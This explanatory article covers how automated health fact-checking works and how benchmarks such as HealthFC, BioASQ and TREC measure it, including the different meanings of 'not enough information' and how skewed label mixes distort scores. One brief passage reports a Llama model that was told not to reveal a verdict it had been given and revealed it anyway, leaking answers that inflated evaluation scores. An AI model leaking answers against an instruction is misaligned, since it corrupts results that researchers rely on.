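# Automated verification of consumer health claims against biomedical literature: what the benchmarks measure and where their label distributions mislead

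## How a health claim is checked automatically and what each verdict means

Automated health fact-checking uses software to judge health claims against medical research. The user enters a claim, either as a statement ("vitamin C prevents colds") or as a yes/no question ("does vitamin C prevent colds?"). The software searches for evidence, usually in scientific papers, and returns one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). Researchers test a system on a benchmark, a set of claims for which people have already decided the right verdicts, and count how often the system's verdicts match.

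Those counts are hard to interpret without knowing what the verdicts mean. Researchers use NEI for at least three different situations, and "refuted" can cover both a treatment that failed in large trials and one that nobody has tested properly. The question of whether melatonin, a hormone that people take as a sleep aid, helps against jet lag shows how this ambiguity arises. *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023), a set of 750 consumer health claims with verdicts from medical experts, includes the melatonin claim and labels it "supported".

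### The medical evidence behind a verdict

Medical researchers test treatments in clinical trials. In a randomised trial of melatonin, for example, researchers randomly assign travellers to take either melatonin or a placebo (a dummy pill), so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. A single trial is often small and can mislead, so a systematic review uses a fixed method to gather all the trials on one question and weigh them together.

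*Melatonin for the prevention and treatment of jet lag* is such a review, published by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them. The reviewers searched five databases and two journals by hand, checked citation lists and asked researchers about unpublished trials. Ten randomised trials met their criteria. In eight of them, melatonin taken close to bedtime at the destination reduced jet lag after flights across five or more time zones. The reviewers called the drug "remarkably effective". Their last search, in 2008, found no new trials.

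Many reviewers rate how far to trust a result like this, separately from which way it points, using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Under the rules in *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flawed trial methods, too few participants for a precise estimate, conflicting results, trials that fit the question only indirectly, or signs that disappointing trials went unpublished. The level also determines the wording. In *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a review that follows the scheme, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate and "may reduce" it at low, while at very low certainty the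 effects are "very uncertain".

The English version of the HealthFC article on melatonin says the drug "may help" more than a placebo. That phrase indicates low certainty, but readers shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because the English is a machine translation from German. Reviewers at the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* were more sceptical, according to Scimex's *Scant evidence for melatonin as jet lag treatment*. They examined the ten randomised trials and four systematic reviews, dating from 1986 to 2005, that supported the drug's UK licence. They accepted that melatonin had eased symptoms in those studies, but found the evidence scant and advised the National Health Service not to pay for it.

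The experts agree on the direction but disagree about the size of the benefit and the strength of the evidence. A one-word verdict records only the direction. Medizin Transparent, the Austrian website from which HealthFC takes its articles and verdicts, uses one symbol for whether a claim is right and another for confidence in the studies (Kerschner, 2018, *Methodenpapier Medizin-transparent*).

### From the question to the verdict

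Most automated systems retrieve documents, select sentences from them, and predict a verdict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used this design, with the same three verdicts, on 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and then checked against it. Medical researchers adopted both the steps and the verdicts.

A claim has to be worded precisely before it can be checked. Kerschner's team splits each question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For melatonin, these might be adults flying across several time zones, melatonin tablets near bedtime, a placebo, and jet lag as rated by the travellers. The automated systems described here skip this step and search with the original question, so they can retrieve evidence that answers a slightly different one. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*,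 give the example of the claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds, which experts had marked as refuted. Their system found a passage about vitamin C making colds shorter and milder, which is a different outcome, and returned "supported".

The system next retrieves evidence. In *Improving Health Question Answering with Reliable and Time-Aware Evidence Retrieval*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) searched 20.6 million abstracts (summaries of research papers) from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They ranked the abstracts with BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. It gives more weight to rare words and repeated words, and corrects for the advantage of long documents. For the melatonin question, "melatonin" and "jet lag" would contribute nearly all of an abstract's score and "help" almost none. The usual alternative, semantic search, turns the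 query and every document into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match, so it can also find papers that use another name for the same condition.

Much of an abstract is background, so a second model picks out the sentences closest in meaning to the claim. In their comparison of knowledge sources, Vladika and Matthes kept the top ten sentences from the top ten documents.

The verdict comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model takes the evidence as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Entailment becomes "supported", contradiction becomes "refuted" and neutral becomes NEI. Cochrane's sentence about the eight successful trials should be labelled entailment. Its sentence about melatonin's role in regulating the body's rhythms should be labelled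 neutral, because a hormone can regulate those rhythms without a tablet of it helping with jet lag. This step compares wording and does not check whether a trial had 20 participants or 2,000.

The system has to combine several pieces of evidence into one verdict. In the comparison of knowledge sources, it joined the ten sentences into a single premise and ran the model once. In the PubMed study, Vladika and Matthes ran the model on each document separately and took a majority vote. Where the test set had only two labels, they counted only the votes for "supported" and "refuted", and a tie went to "refuted". The same votes can therefore produce different verdicts depending on which labels are allowed. For example, if ten abstracts on melatonin yield four votes for "supported", one for "refuted" and five for NEI, the verdict is NEI with three labels but "supported" with two. If the votes are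 two for "supported", two for "refuted" and six for NEI, the verdict is NEI with three labels and "refuted" with two.

The vote also gives a Cochrane review of ten trials the same weight as one small trial, which is a weakness in medicine. Vladika and Matthes call majority voting a convenience that loses information about disagreement. Many systems now pass the retrieved text to a generative language model that writes the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can take over the comparing and combining, but a poor search still makes the answer unreliable.

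### Three meanings of "not enough information"

Sometimes NEI means that the search found nothing. In SciFact, a dataset of claims from research papers, it marks claims for which the dataset's own collection holds no evidence. NEI would be correct in this sense if the melatonin question were checked against a collection of cancer abstracts. A system can also find nothing when the evidence is there. Vladika and colleagues gave a model the full article on whether brain training boosts intelligence, which included sentences that refute the claim. The model scored every sentence below the 0.5 cut-off for selection, so it passed none of them on and returned NEI.

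In other cases the system has a passage, but the passage doesn't settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose NEI for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the passage describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. The sentence about melatonin and the body's rhythms is a medical example of the same problem. Their NEI claims came with no evidence for training a model, so Thorne and colleagues paired each claim with a sentence from the closest Wikipedia page or with one picked at random. Training on these pairs teaches a model to spot a mismatch between claim and passage, but the pairs include nothing like a medical review that addresses the claim directly and finds the trials too weak to decide it.

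In HealthFC, NEI refers to that last situation. Medical reviewers searched for studies and either found no relevant ones or found them too poor for a reliable verdict. For example, according to the article on cat's claw, a herbal remedy, the available studies allow no reliable estimate of whether it eases rheumatoid arthritis or osteoarthritis. The best model in the pipeline tests gave the verdict "supported". One of the sentences it had selected was about anti-inflammatory effects in laboratory and animal studies, which Kerschner's rules exclude from the assessment.

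Only this third use of the label tells a patient anything about medicine. A larger collection or a lower cut-off may fix an empty search, and a better passage may replace an irrelevant one, without anyone learning anything new about the treatment. The verdict on cat's claw should stand until someone runs better trials. When experts find no studies, that is much stronger evidence of a gap in research than a failed keyword query, because experts search more thoroughly. Kerschner's team routinely searches PubMed and the Cochrane Library, has a second person check the search terms beforehand, and goes through reference lists by hand when evidence is thin. If the team still finds nothing, there are probably no studies to find.

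The label's name doesn't distinguish these situations. A table of health datasets in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) lists the label as NOINFO in SciFact, NEUTRAL in HealthVer and NEI in CoVERT, while FEVER and HealthFC use the same name with different meanings. Natural language inference (NLI) makes the distinction harder still, since "neutral" is the natural output both for a passage on another subject and for a passage that reports inconclusive trials.

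### Refuted and unproven

A refuted claim has evidence against it, while an unproven claim only lacks good evidence for it and belongs under NEI as HealthFC uses the label. The claim that vitamin C prevents colds is refuted, because a Cochrane review found that taking a gram or more a day doesn't change how often people in the general community catch them. The claim that cat's claw helps sore joints is unproven. The first verdict is a reason to stop taking vitamin C to prevent colds, but the second means only that nobody knows whether cat's claw works.

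Doctors and statisticians also confuse a lack of evidence for an effect with evidence that there is none. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference, because most trials are too small to detect a worthwhile one. They describe a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers reported a calculation showing that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had 100, which left a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about if it existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

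Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five of which showed a statistically significant benefit. When pooled, the trials showed 22% fewer deaths with treatment. A system that treated each "no significant difference" as a contradiction and took a majority vote would reject the treatment by 19 to 5.

Evidence can still justify saying that a treatment does not work. In an explainer for Cochrane UK, Martin Burton imagines a drug that raises the share of people who can see in the dark from 5% to 5.5%. A trial with 40 participants would have almost no chance of detecting that increase. If a trial with a million people in each group found no difference, any remaining effect would be too small to matter, and reviewers could fairly call the drug ineffective. A "refuted" verdict needs evidence from enough participants to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

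Published sentences often leave unclear whether a treatment is ineffective or only unproven. In one comparison by Vladika and Matthes, the experts' verdict on ginkgo for tinnitus is "refuted". The system reached the same verdict from a Wikipedia passage citing systematic reviews that show "no evidence for effectiveness", but read literally, that phrase could equally describe an unproven treatment.

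### Scoring a system

All the usual scores are calculated from one table of counts. The table below uses invented figures for 100 claims, with the experts' verdicts in the rows and the system's in the columns.

| Experts' verdict | System: supported | System: refuted | System: NEI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Refuted | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| NEI | 12 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
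| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 40 + 10 + 12 out of 100, or 62%.

Precision and recall apply to one label at a time. Precision for "supported" is the share of the system's "supported" verdicts that are right, 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of truly supported claims that the system finds, 40 of 50, or 80%. A system can buy recall by saying "supported" more often, usually at a cost in precision, so researchers combine the two in the F1 score:

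F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 scores are 0.73 for "supported", 0.50 for "refuted" and 0.48 for NEI. Macro F1 is their unweighted average, 0.57, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that answered "supported" to every claim here would reach 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67 for "supported", but a macro F1 of only 0.22.

The HealthFC baselines and the PubMed study use macro F1. The comparison of knowledge sources uses F1 for the "supported" label alone, even though one of its column headings reads "F1 Macro", so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

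The true positive rate is another name for recall on "supported", here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of truly refuted claims that the system labels "supported", here 8 of 20, or 40%. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so neither changes merely because a test set has more true or more false claims. This makes them the starting point for recalculating a score for a different mix of claims. Both rates exclude the NEI row, so they leave out the 12 unsettled claims that the system labeled "supported" in this example, which outnumber the 8 refuted claims it gave the same label.

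## HealthFC, a set of consumer questions judged by medical reviewers

Most of HealthFC's 750 claims are unsettled: 423 are labeled NEI (not enough information), 202 supported and 125 refuted. Reviewers at the website Medizin Transparent wrote the verdicts to inform the public, not to test software, so the label mix depends on what the site's readers asked and how much evidence its reviewers required.

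### How Medizin Transparent reaches a verdict

Cochrane's Austrian branch has run Medizin Transparent since 2011 at the university in Krems, with public funding. Most topics come from readers, who can submit claims for free, but the team also takes up claims that get wide news coverage. It first concentrated on the mass media and later widened its scope, according to EFCSN's *Medizin transparent* (2024), the site's application to a European network of fact-checkers. A claim has to concern the effect of a treatment, a diagnostic test or a possible health hazard. Kerschner (2020), in *medizin-transparent.at*, gives the example of the claim that chlorine dioxide, a bleach, kills the coronavirus, and says each article takes about a week of work.

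According to Kerschner's methods paper, one team member turns the claim into a precise question, searches for studies and decides which ones to use. If there is a sound systematic review no more than three years old, the team uses no other type of study. Otherwise it looks for individual randomised trials. If there are none, or if trials can't answer the question, it accepts observational studies that have a comparison group. Such studies matter for suspected hazards, since researchers can't randomly assign people to something that might poison them. The team reads studies in English and German, and in other languages only if a colleague knows them.

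The same person then rates each study with a standard checklist and the evidence as a whole with an adapted version of GRADE. A second person checks the question, the search terms, the choice of studies, both sets of ratings and whether the conclusion is plausible. A team member with journalistic experience writes the article, a colleague edits the language and a physician checks the medical facts.

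Most makers of test sets don't have the resources to be nearly this careful. However, the second reviewer checks the first one's work instead of judging the claim independently, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would disagree.

### From German articles to a test set

Vladika and colleagues scraped the articles from the site and converted its ratings into the three usual verdicts. For supported and refuted claims, they also kept the level of evidence (low, medium or high). They used DeepL to translate the German claims and the short summary at the top of each article. The free version of DeepL limits the length of a text, so they used Opus-MT for the articles themselves. They read every translated article and corrected the mistakes they noticed.

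Each claim comes with one article, averaging 857 words. Two computer scientists on the research team marked up to five sentences in each article that bear directly on whether the claim is true. They read the verdict first, so they knew which conclusion the sentences had to support. On average they marked 3.4 sentences out of 59. To test their consistency, both marked the same 50 articles and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, which is typical for this kind of work. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with a maximum of 1. Here it measures agreement only on the choice of sentences, not on the medical verdicts.

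Readers of Medizin Transparent ask most often about dietary supplements (18% of articles) and nutrition (15%). Cancer, also among the ten most common topics, accounts for 7%. Because the readers speak German, a few claims concern products that are little known elsewhere, such as LaVita, a supplement claimed to improve health or performance. Vladika and colleagues expect the great majority of claims to apply in any country, which seems reasonable for questions about vitamin C or melatonin.

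The age of the verdicts is a more serious limit. They show what the site's reviewers had concluded by the end of 2022, and many are much older. Kerschner's team aims to update each article at least every five years. In an early version of their paper, Vladika and colleagues wrote that the team periodically checked all claims, but in the published version they mention only "some selected claims". They also warn that verdicts from before 2018, when the site revised its guidelines, are especially likely to be out of date. By their yearly counts, 353 of the 750 articles are that old. A system that finds a newer trial can therefore lose points for a correct answer.

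### Why most of the claims are unsettled

NEI claims make up 56% of HealthFC, supported claims 27% and refuted claims 17%. Vladika and colleagues attribute the large share of NEI claims to the complexity of health research, Cochrane's strict rules for reaching a firm conclusion, and the fact that studies on many claims are still under way. Even for the supported and refuted claims, most of the evidence is at the low end of the three-level scale.

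The HealthFC paper compares this skew with a study of Cochrane reviews. It reports that 6% of treatments in that study had high-quality evidence and a further 20% had moderate-quality evidence, but the original figures are different. The study, *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022), drew a random sample of 2,428 reviews published between 2008 and early 2021 and analysed 1,567 treatments that had a GRADE rating and a comparison with a placebo, no treatment or usual care.

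| Best evidence for the treatment | Treatments | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| High quality on the first main outcome | 158 | 10.1% |
| High quality on another main outcome only | 31 | 2.0% |
| Moderate quality | 472 | 30.1% |
| Low quality | 533 | 34.0% |
| Very low quality | 373 | 23.8% |

The 6% refers to a narrower group of 87 treatments (5.6%) that had high-quality evidence on the first main outcome, a positive and statistically significant result, and a judgment from the reviewers that the treatment was beneficial. The study has no figure matching the 20%. Howick and colleagues report 30.1% for moderate quality in their results and 26% in their discussion. Their title is easy to misread when shortened, because it continues "according to high quality evidence". Most of the treatments lacked strong proof of benefit, but this does not mean they failed.

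Strong evidence is rare in either set of figures, so HealthFC's skew towards low evidence levels is expected. Its topics probably increase the skew. In the Cochrane sample, 64 of 820 drug treatments passed the full test behind the 5.6%, compared with only one of 62 dietary treatments and none of 46 alternative treatments. The dietary and alternative groups are small, but they are close to what Medizin Transparent's readers ask about.

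Weak evidence doesn't fully explain the NEI majority, though. HealthFC claims can be labelled supported or refuted on a low level of evidence, so the NEI label presumably starts at a GRADE rating of very low. Less than a quarter of the treatments in the Cochrane sample had nothing better than very low-quality evidence, whereas 56% of HealthFC claims are labelled NEI. One likely reason is that Howick and colleagues counted only treatments that had been reviewed and graded, excluding 875 reviews without a GRADE rating, while readers of a health website also ask about products that nobody has tested properly.

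An older study comes closer to HealthFC's figure of 56%. For *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*, researchers coded the conclusions of 852 reviews from 2010 and early 2011. In 58.0% of them, the reviewers had found insufficient evidence to support or refute a treatment. But many reviews covered several treatments and counted in more than one category, and 48.5% found at least one treatment effective. The close match is therefore partly luck, although both studies show that careful reviewers often can't reach a verdict.

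The 56% share of NEI claims in HealthFC is not an estimate for health claims in general. People are more likely to write to a fact-checker when they are unsure, and few would ask whether smoking causes cancer. Users of a chatbot or search engine may ask a larger or smaller share of settled questions than Medizin Transparent's readers do. Many later tests on HealthFC use a very different mix of labels because the researchers removed the NEI claims and kept only the other 327.

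### How well models read the articles

In 2023, Vladika and colleagues trained several language models on HealthFC to give later researchers a baseline. Because the dataset has only 750 claims, they used five-fold cross-validation instead of a fixed test set. They divided the claims into five groups of 150 with the same label mix, trained a model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested on every group once, then averaged the five macro F1 scores, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. Each group has only 25 refuted claims, so misclassifying one more lowers recall on that label by four points.

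HealthFC tests two kinds of system. In the pipeline, one model scores each sentence of the article and passes on at most five, and a second model predicts the verdict from them. The joint system reads the claim and the article together, cutting off the ends of the longest articles, and learns to select sentences and predict the verdict at the same time. The best model in both designs was DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model that is good at natural language inference. In the pipeline it scored 65.1, against 57.2 for BioBERT, which had extra training on biomedical abstracts. Skill at inference seems to have helped more than knowledge of medical vocabulary.

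These are DeBERTa's scores for predicting the verdict from different material:

| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| The claim alone | 39.3 |
| The claim and Google snippets | 44.4 |
| The claim and the article's short summary | 51.2 |
| The claim and the article, pipeline | 65.1 |
| The claim and the article, joint system | 67.5 |
| The claim and the hand-picked sentences | 81.9 |

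For comparison, a program that always answered NEI would be right on 56% of claims but have a macro F1 of 24. One that guessed at random in proportion to the label mix would have a macro F1 of about 33. DeBERTa scored slightly higher than that when given only the claim, so the wording of the claims is of little help in predicting the label, and a model needs evidence to do well.

With DeBERTa, the joint system's lead over the pipeline is too small to mean much, since the scores of both varied between the five groups with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With BERT, an older and weaker model, the lead was large, at 66.9 to 50.1. The pipeline scores each sentence without the sentences around it, which makes one such as "only a few patients were involved" hard to interpret.

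DeBERTa scored almost 17 points higher with hand-picked sentences than in the pipeline, so a large part of the difficulty is finding the right sentences in an article of about 60. Part of the gap may also arise because the verdict model was trained only on hand-picked sentences, while the pipeline test used whatever the first model selected.

All of the scores from 65.1 upwards measure reading comprehension. The reviewers at Medizin Transparent have already found the studies, judged their quality and written a conclusion in plain language. The model has to find that conclusion in the article and match it to a label. The hand-picked sentences make this easier still, because the people who chose them knew the verdict. A new question has no such article, so a system would have to weigh the trials itself. Because each claim comes with one article, the benchmark also doesn't test how a system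 handles two sources that disagree.

The test with Google snippets is closer to real use. Vladika and colleagues searched for each claim in English on 1 September 2023 and gave the model the snippets from the first ten results. It scored 44.4, more than 20 points below either system that was given the article. This score probably understates what a web search can do, because the snippets are fragments and the model never opened the pages.

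Only one of the tests covered the strength of the evidence. DeBERTa had to predict whether it was low, medium or high, and scored 42.2, where guessing would give about 33. Vladika and colleagues caution that these labels are uncertain, because people who apply GRADE to the same studies don't always agree. Even so, the model apparently predicts a reviewer's confidence in a conclusion only a little better than guessing, though it predicts the conclusion correctly two times out of three.

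The score of 51.2 for the summaries is surprising, because each summary is the site's own short answer to the question and should be the easiest text to read. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues found something similar with newer models in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 the hand-picked sentences, with and without the summary. Adding the summary lowered the performance of GPT-4o mini and Qwen by around 10% and helped only Llama.

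The reviewers' wording may be part of the reason. For the claim that masks reduce coronavirus infections when many people wear them, the reviewers write in their summary that international studies point to fewer infections, but that nobody can say exactly how large the effect is. The site's verdict is "supported", but a model could easily label the claim NEI because of the uncertainty about the size of the effect.

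Dhaini and colleagues also had language models write new explanations, and those from a Llama model raised the average macro F1 of the three newer models by 5 to 10 points. At least some of the gain probably came from leaked answers rather than better reasoning, because the researchers had given the Llama model the correct verdict. They told it not to reveal the verdict, but it wrote in its explanation for the mask claim that the evidence supports the claim.

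### How an unsettled claim became "supported"

A system can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right article, as happened with cat's claw and joint disease. Vladika and colleagues had marked two sentences in that article. One was about the lack of a reliable estimate, and the other was "We can't make any statements about effectiveness", which means the same as the NEI verdict.

DeBERTa's pipeline selected five other sentences. Two gave background on how much people with joint disease suffer and on the market for remedies that promise quick relief. The third mentioned a possible anti-inflammatory effect in laboratory and animal studies. According to the last two, the studies had involved only a few patients, very different preparations and various joint diseases. The second model predicted "supported" from these five sentences.

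Vladika and colleagues blame the selection, writing that the model had retrieved only text about a possible benefit, but that is only partly right. The last two sentences describe weaknesses in the evidence, and a doctor reading them would probably have chosen NEI without seeing the conclusion. The model had this information and still gave the wrong verdict, probably because it compared wording, as described earlier. Only one of the five sentences mentions an effect, that effect is favourable, and nothing in the other four contradicts the claim.

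This mistake is bad for patients because it turns a result from animals into a reason to buy the product. Macro F1 doesn't show how common the mistake is. A score of 65.1 could come from a system that often calls unsettled claims "supported" or from one that often calls supported claims NEI, and the second system would be much safer.

In another example, the claim was that microwaved vegetables are less healthy than vegetables cooked in other ways. The reviewers had refuted it, but the pipeline returned "supported". This time it had found one of the marked sentences, along with a sentence explaining that microwaving is better than other methods for some vegetables and worse for others. Vladika and colleagues think the mixed evidence caused the error.

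The translation may have contributed. In the English version of the marked sentence, "microwave ingredients" are not destroyed, and something is "simply too unhealthy to eat altogether". The German author presumably meant that people who live on microwave meals have a poor diet overall, but a literal reader would take it to mean that the food is unhealthy. The researchers missed this sentence in their corrections.

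It is unclear how often translation causes such errors. Vladika and colleagues tested one multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on both versions of HealthFC, where it scored 58.4 in German and 60.4 in English. The difference is well within the variation between the five groups, and the researchers attribute the higher English score to the larger share of English in the model's original training. A model that handled German as well as English might do better on the reviewers' original German articles.

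## Yes-or-no questions from BioASQ and TREC

Vladika and Matthes tested their PubMed search system on questions from HealthFC, BioASQ-7b and TREC-Health. BioASQ-7b has 745 questions by biomedical researchers, and TREC-Health has 113 questions about everyday health. Every BioASQ and TREC-Health question has the answer "yes" or "no", which Vladika and Matthes treat as supported and refuted, so neither set contains an unsettled claim. The answer is "yes" for 82% of the BioASQ questions and 54% of the TREC-Health questions. Among the HealthFC claims with a firm verdict, 62% are supported.

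These figures depend on who wrote the questions, what evidence the writers required and, for most of TREC-Health, a decision to include equal numbers of each answer, so none of them is an estimate of how often a popular health claim is true.

### Why BioASQ leans towards "yes"

BioASQ is a yearly competition, launched in 2012, for systems that search biomedical papers and answer questions from them. Biomedical experts write the questions, which are meant to reflect what they need to know in their own work. For each question, they also choose relevant PubMed documents and passages and write an answer. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, report that the questions from earlier years come with an average of 10.7 documents and 14.0 passages each. About a quarter of the questions are yes/no, and the rest ask for a name, a list of names or a summary.

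*Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) quotes the yes/no question "Is the protein Papilin secreted?" along with its evidence, a passage that lists papilin among secreted proteins. The example suggests why the answer is "yes" for 614 of the 745 questions in BioASQ-7b and "no" for only 131. An expert who has read that papilin is secreted can turn that finding into a question and already has the passage to prove the answer. For a "no", the expert needs a paper reporting that something isn't so, and such papers are probably harder to find. Consumers' questions often start from an advertisement or a rumour instead of a paper.

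With this mix, a program that always answered "yes" would reach 82% accuracy. Its macro F1 would be only 0.45, because it would score 0.90 on "yes" and zero on "no". Macro F1 over the two answers was the official measure for yes/no questions in 2026 and in 2025 (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of BioASQ 2025*). It prevents a system from scoring well just because most answers are "yes", but it makes the score sensitive to the few "no" questions. In BioASQ-7b, one wrong answer to a "no" question lowers recall on its label nearly five times as much as one wrong answer to a "yes" question.

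BioASQ-7b comes from the seventh edition of the competition, which is now in its fourteenth. The organisers list 82 yes/no test questions for 2025 and 65 for 2026 but don't give separate counts for "yes" and "no" answers. Part of the 2026 split can be calculated from that year's scores.

The fourth batch of test questions that year contained 16 yes/no questions, and the best system that had to find its own evidence scored 0.935. Two mistakes would have put it below 0.88, so it made exactly one. A single mistake counts once against each label, so the F1 for a label with *c* correct answers is:

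F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 1)

With 15 correct answers, an average score of 0.935 is possible only if nine have one label and six the other, since (18/19 + 12/13) / 2 = 0.935. In the second batch, which had 21 yes/no questions and a best score of 0.948, the correct answers must divide into 13 and seven. Including the one question that the system got wrong in each batch, the answer was "yes" for at most 10 of the 16 questions and 14 of the 21. Together, that is no more than 65%, well below the 82% in BioASQ-7b. The best scores in the other two batches were perfect, so they don't show the mix of labels. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the answer to new BioASQ questions is "yes" as often as it was for the old ones.

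The same scores show that the yes/no questions no longer separate the best systems. When systems received the material chosen by experts, the top ones made no mistakes in any of the four batches. Without that material, the best system in each batch made at most one mistake. Each batch has only 11 to 21 yes/no questions and dozens of systems compete, so luck probably helped, but it can hardly explain such consistent results.

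Finding the documents was much harder, with the best rankings scoring between 0.21 and 0.28 on a measure that reaches 1 when all the experts' documents come first. In 2025, too, the top yes/no scores were nearly as high without the experts' material as with it. Nentidis and colleagues attribute this to language models, which can apparently answer many of these questions without the right documents. A correct "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a system found the supporting research, which a health fact-checker has to show its users.

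BioASQ is also a poor test of how well a system handles consumers' wording. Jin and colleagues class it as scientific question answering and treat consumer health as a separate field. They write that consumers make spelling and grammar mistakes, use non-standard medical terms and ask about several things at once, none of which happens in the BioASQ question about papilin.

### What BioASQ does with open questions

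In Synergy, a separate part of the BioASQ competition, experts ask about developing topics, such as rare diseases or new infections, without knowing whether a definite answer exists. Systems send them documents over four rounds, and the experts mark a question as ready once they have enough material to answer it.

In 2025, 59 of 74 questions became ready to answer. In 2026, none of the 63 new questions was ready in the first round, but 61 were by the end. The organisers score answers only to questions marked as ready, so a system gets no credit for recognising that there is still too little evidence.

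The 15 questions left over in 2025 aren't necessarily unsettled in HealthFC's sense. Synergy's experts judge only what the systems retrieve, so a question can stay open either because the search was poor or because the research is lacking.

### Four years of health questions at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of competitions for search systems. From 2019 to 2022, TREC included a track on health searches. Each "topic" in the track has a test question, a short search query and an explanation for the people who judge the results.

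The 2019 track, then called the Decision Track, had 51 topics. The TREC Health Misinformation Track guidelines give the example "Can exercises treat scoliosis?" and link it to a Cochrane review. NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* (2020) lists the possible values for the accepted medical opinion on a treatment as helpful, not helpful or inconclusive. Assessors could also judge that a web page presented the evidence as inconclusive, and the page counted as correct if that matched the accepted opinion. The later tracks did not have this option.

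In 2020 the organisers devoted the track to COVID-19 and used a collection of news articles from January to April of that year. The abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* quotes the question "Can gargling salt water prevent COVID-19?" According to *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021), two of the 50 official topics were the same, leaving 49. Each had a yes or no answer, although researchers had only just begun to study the disease.

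The last two tracks returned to health in general, with 50 topics each. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes an even division between helpful and unhelpful treatments. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues) reports an even division between "yes" and "no" answers.

By then the organisers no longer required a Cochrane review and accepted any source they considered credible. They relied on a page from UW Health, an American hospital group, for "Should I apply ice to a burn?" and on a page from the lubricant's own website for "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?" Both answers are "no", which is sensible advice.

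But "no" in TREC has a broader meaning than "refuted" in HealthFC. If Medizin Transparent's reviewers took up the WD-40 claim, they would probably find no trials of the lubricant on human joints, and under their rules the verdict would be NEI. TREC's organisers had to choose between two answers, so an untested treatment with no evidence in its favour became a "no". It's unclear how many "no" topics involve untested treatments. Pooling TREC and HealthFC results therefore mixes treatments that failed in trials with treatments that nobody has tested.

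### Scoring search results by help and harm

Ordinary search metrics give credit for relevant pages and none for the rest. In health searches a relevant page can be wrong, and the TREC organisers' 2019 guidelines already asked participants to rank irrelevant pages above incorrect ones. For later tracks, the organisers used a measure called compatibility, which penalises systems for showing harmful pages.

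In the 2021 version, NIST's assessors judged how useful a page was for the question, how credible its source was, and whether it supported the treatment, advised against it or took no side. They did not consult the organisers' answer. A page counts as correct if it supports a helpful treatment or advises against an unhelpful one, and as incorrect if it does the reverse.

The organisers then ranked all the pages in one order of preference. For ice on a burn, a very useful page from an excellent source that advises against ice gets the top value, 12. A correct page with low credibility gets 7 or 8, a useful page that takes no side gets 1 to 6, and a useless page gets 0. Pages that recommend ice get −1 to −3. The most credible of these get the lowest value, presumably because readers are most likely to believe them.

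Compatibility measures how similar a system's ranking is to an ideal ranking. It compares the tops of the two lists at increasing depths and gives the first few results the most weight. The organisers calculate it twice, once against an ideal list of helpful pages (all those with positive values) and once against a list of harmful pages, worst first. A good system scores high on the first and low on the second. In 2022 the main score was the difference between the two.

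These are some of the results from 2021:

| System | Help | Harm | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain keyword search (BM25) | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.02 |
| BM25, with results reordered by a language model | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.04 |
| Separate models for usefulness, stance and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.04 |
| BM25, reordered with knowledge of the right answer | 0.298 | 0.040 | 0.26 |

The plain keyword search matched the list of harmful pages better than the list of helpful ones. The next two systems have the same difference between their helpful and harmful scores, but the one with the language model showed more harmful material than the keyword search did. The system with separate models looks safer for patients, which the difference alone doesn't show.

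The last system had an unfair advantage because its makers had rewritten each question to agree with the organisers' answer. Its large lead suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing which answer is right. In *Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation*, Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues (2022) used older questions with known answers to learn which websites to trust. They then predicted the 2021 answers, which they had not been given, with 76% accuracy and ranked pages that agreed with their predictions higher. The difference rose to 0.129, three times the best earlier result for a fully automatic system.

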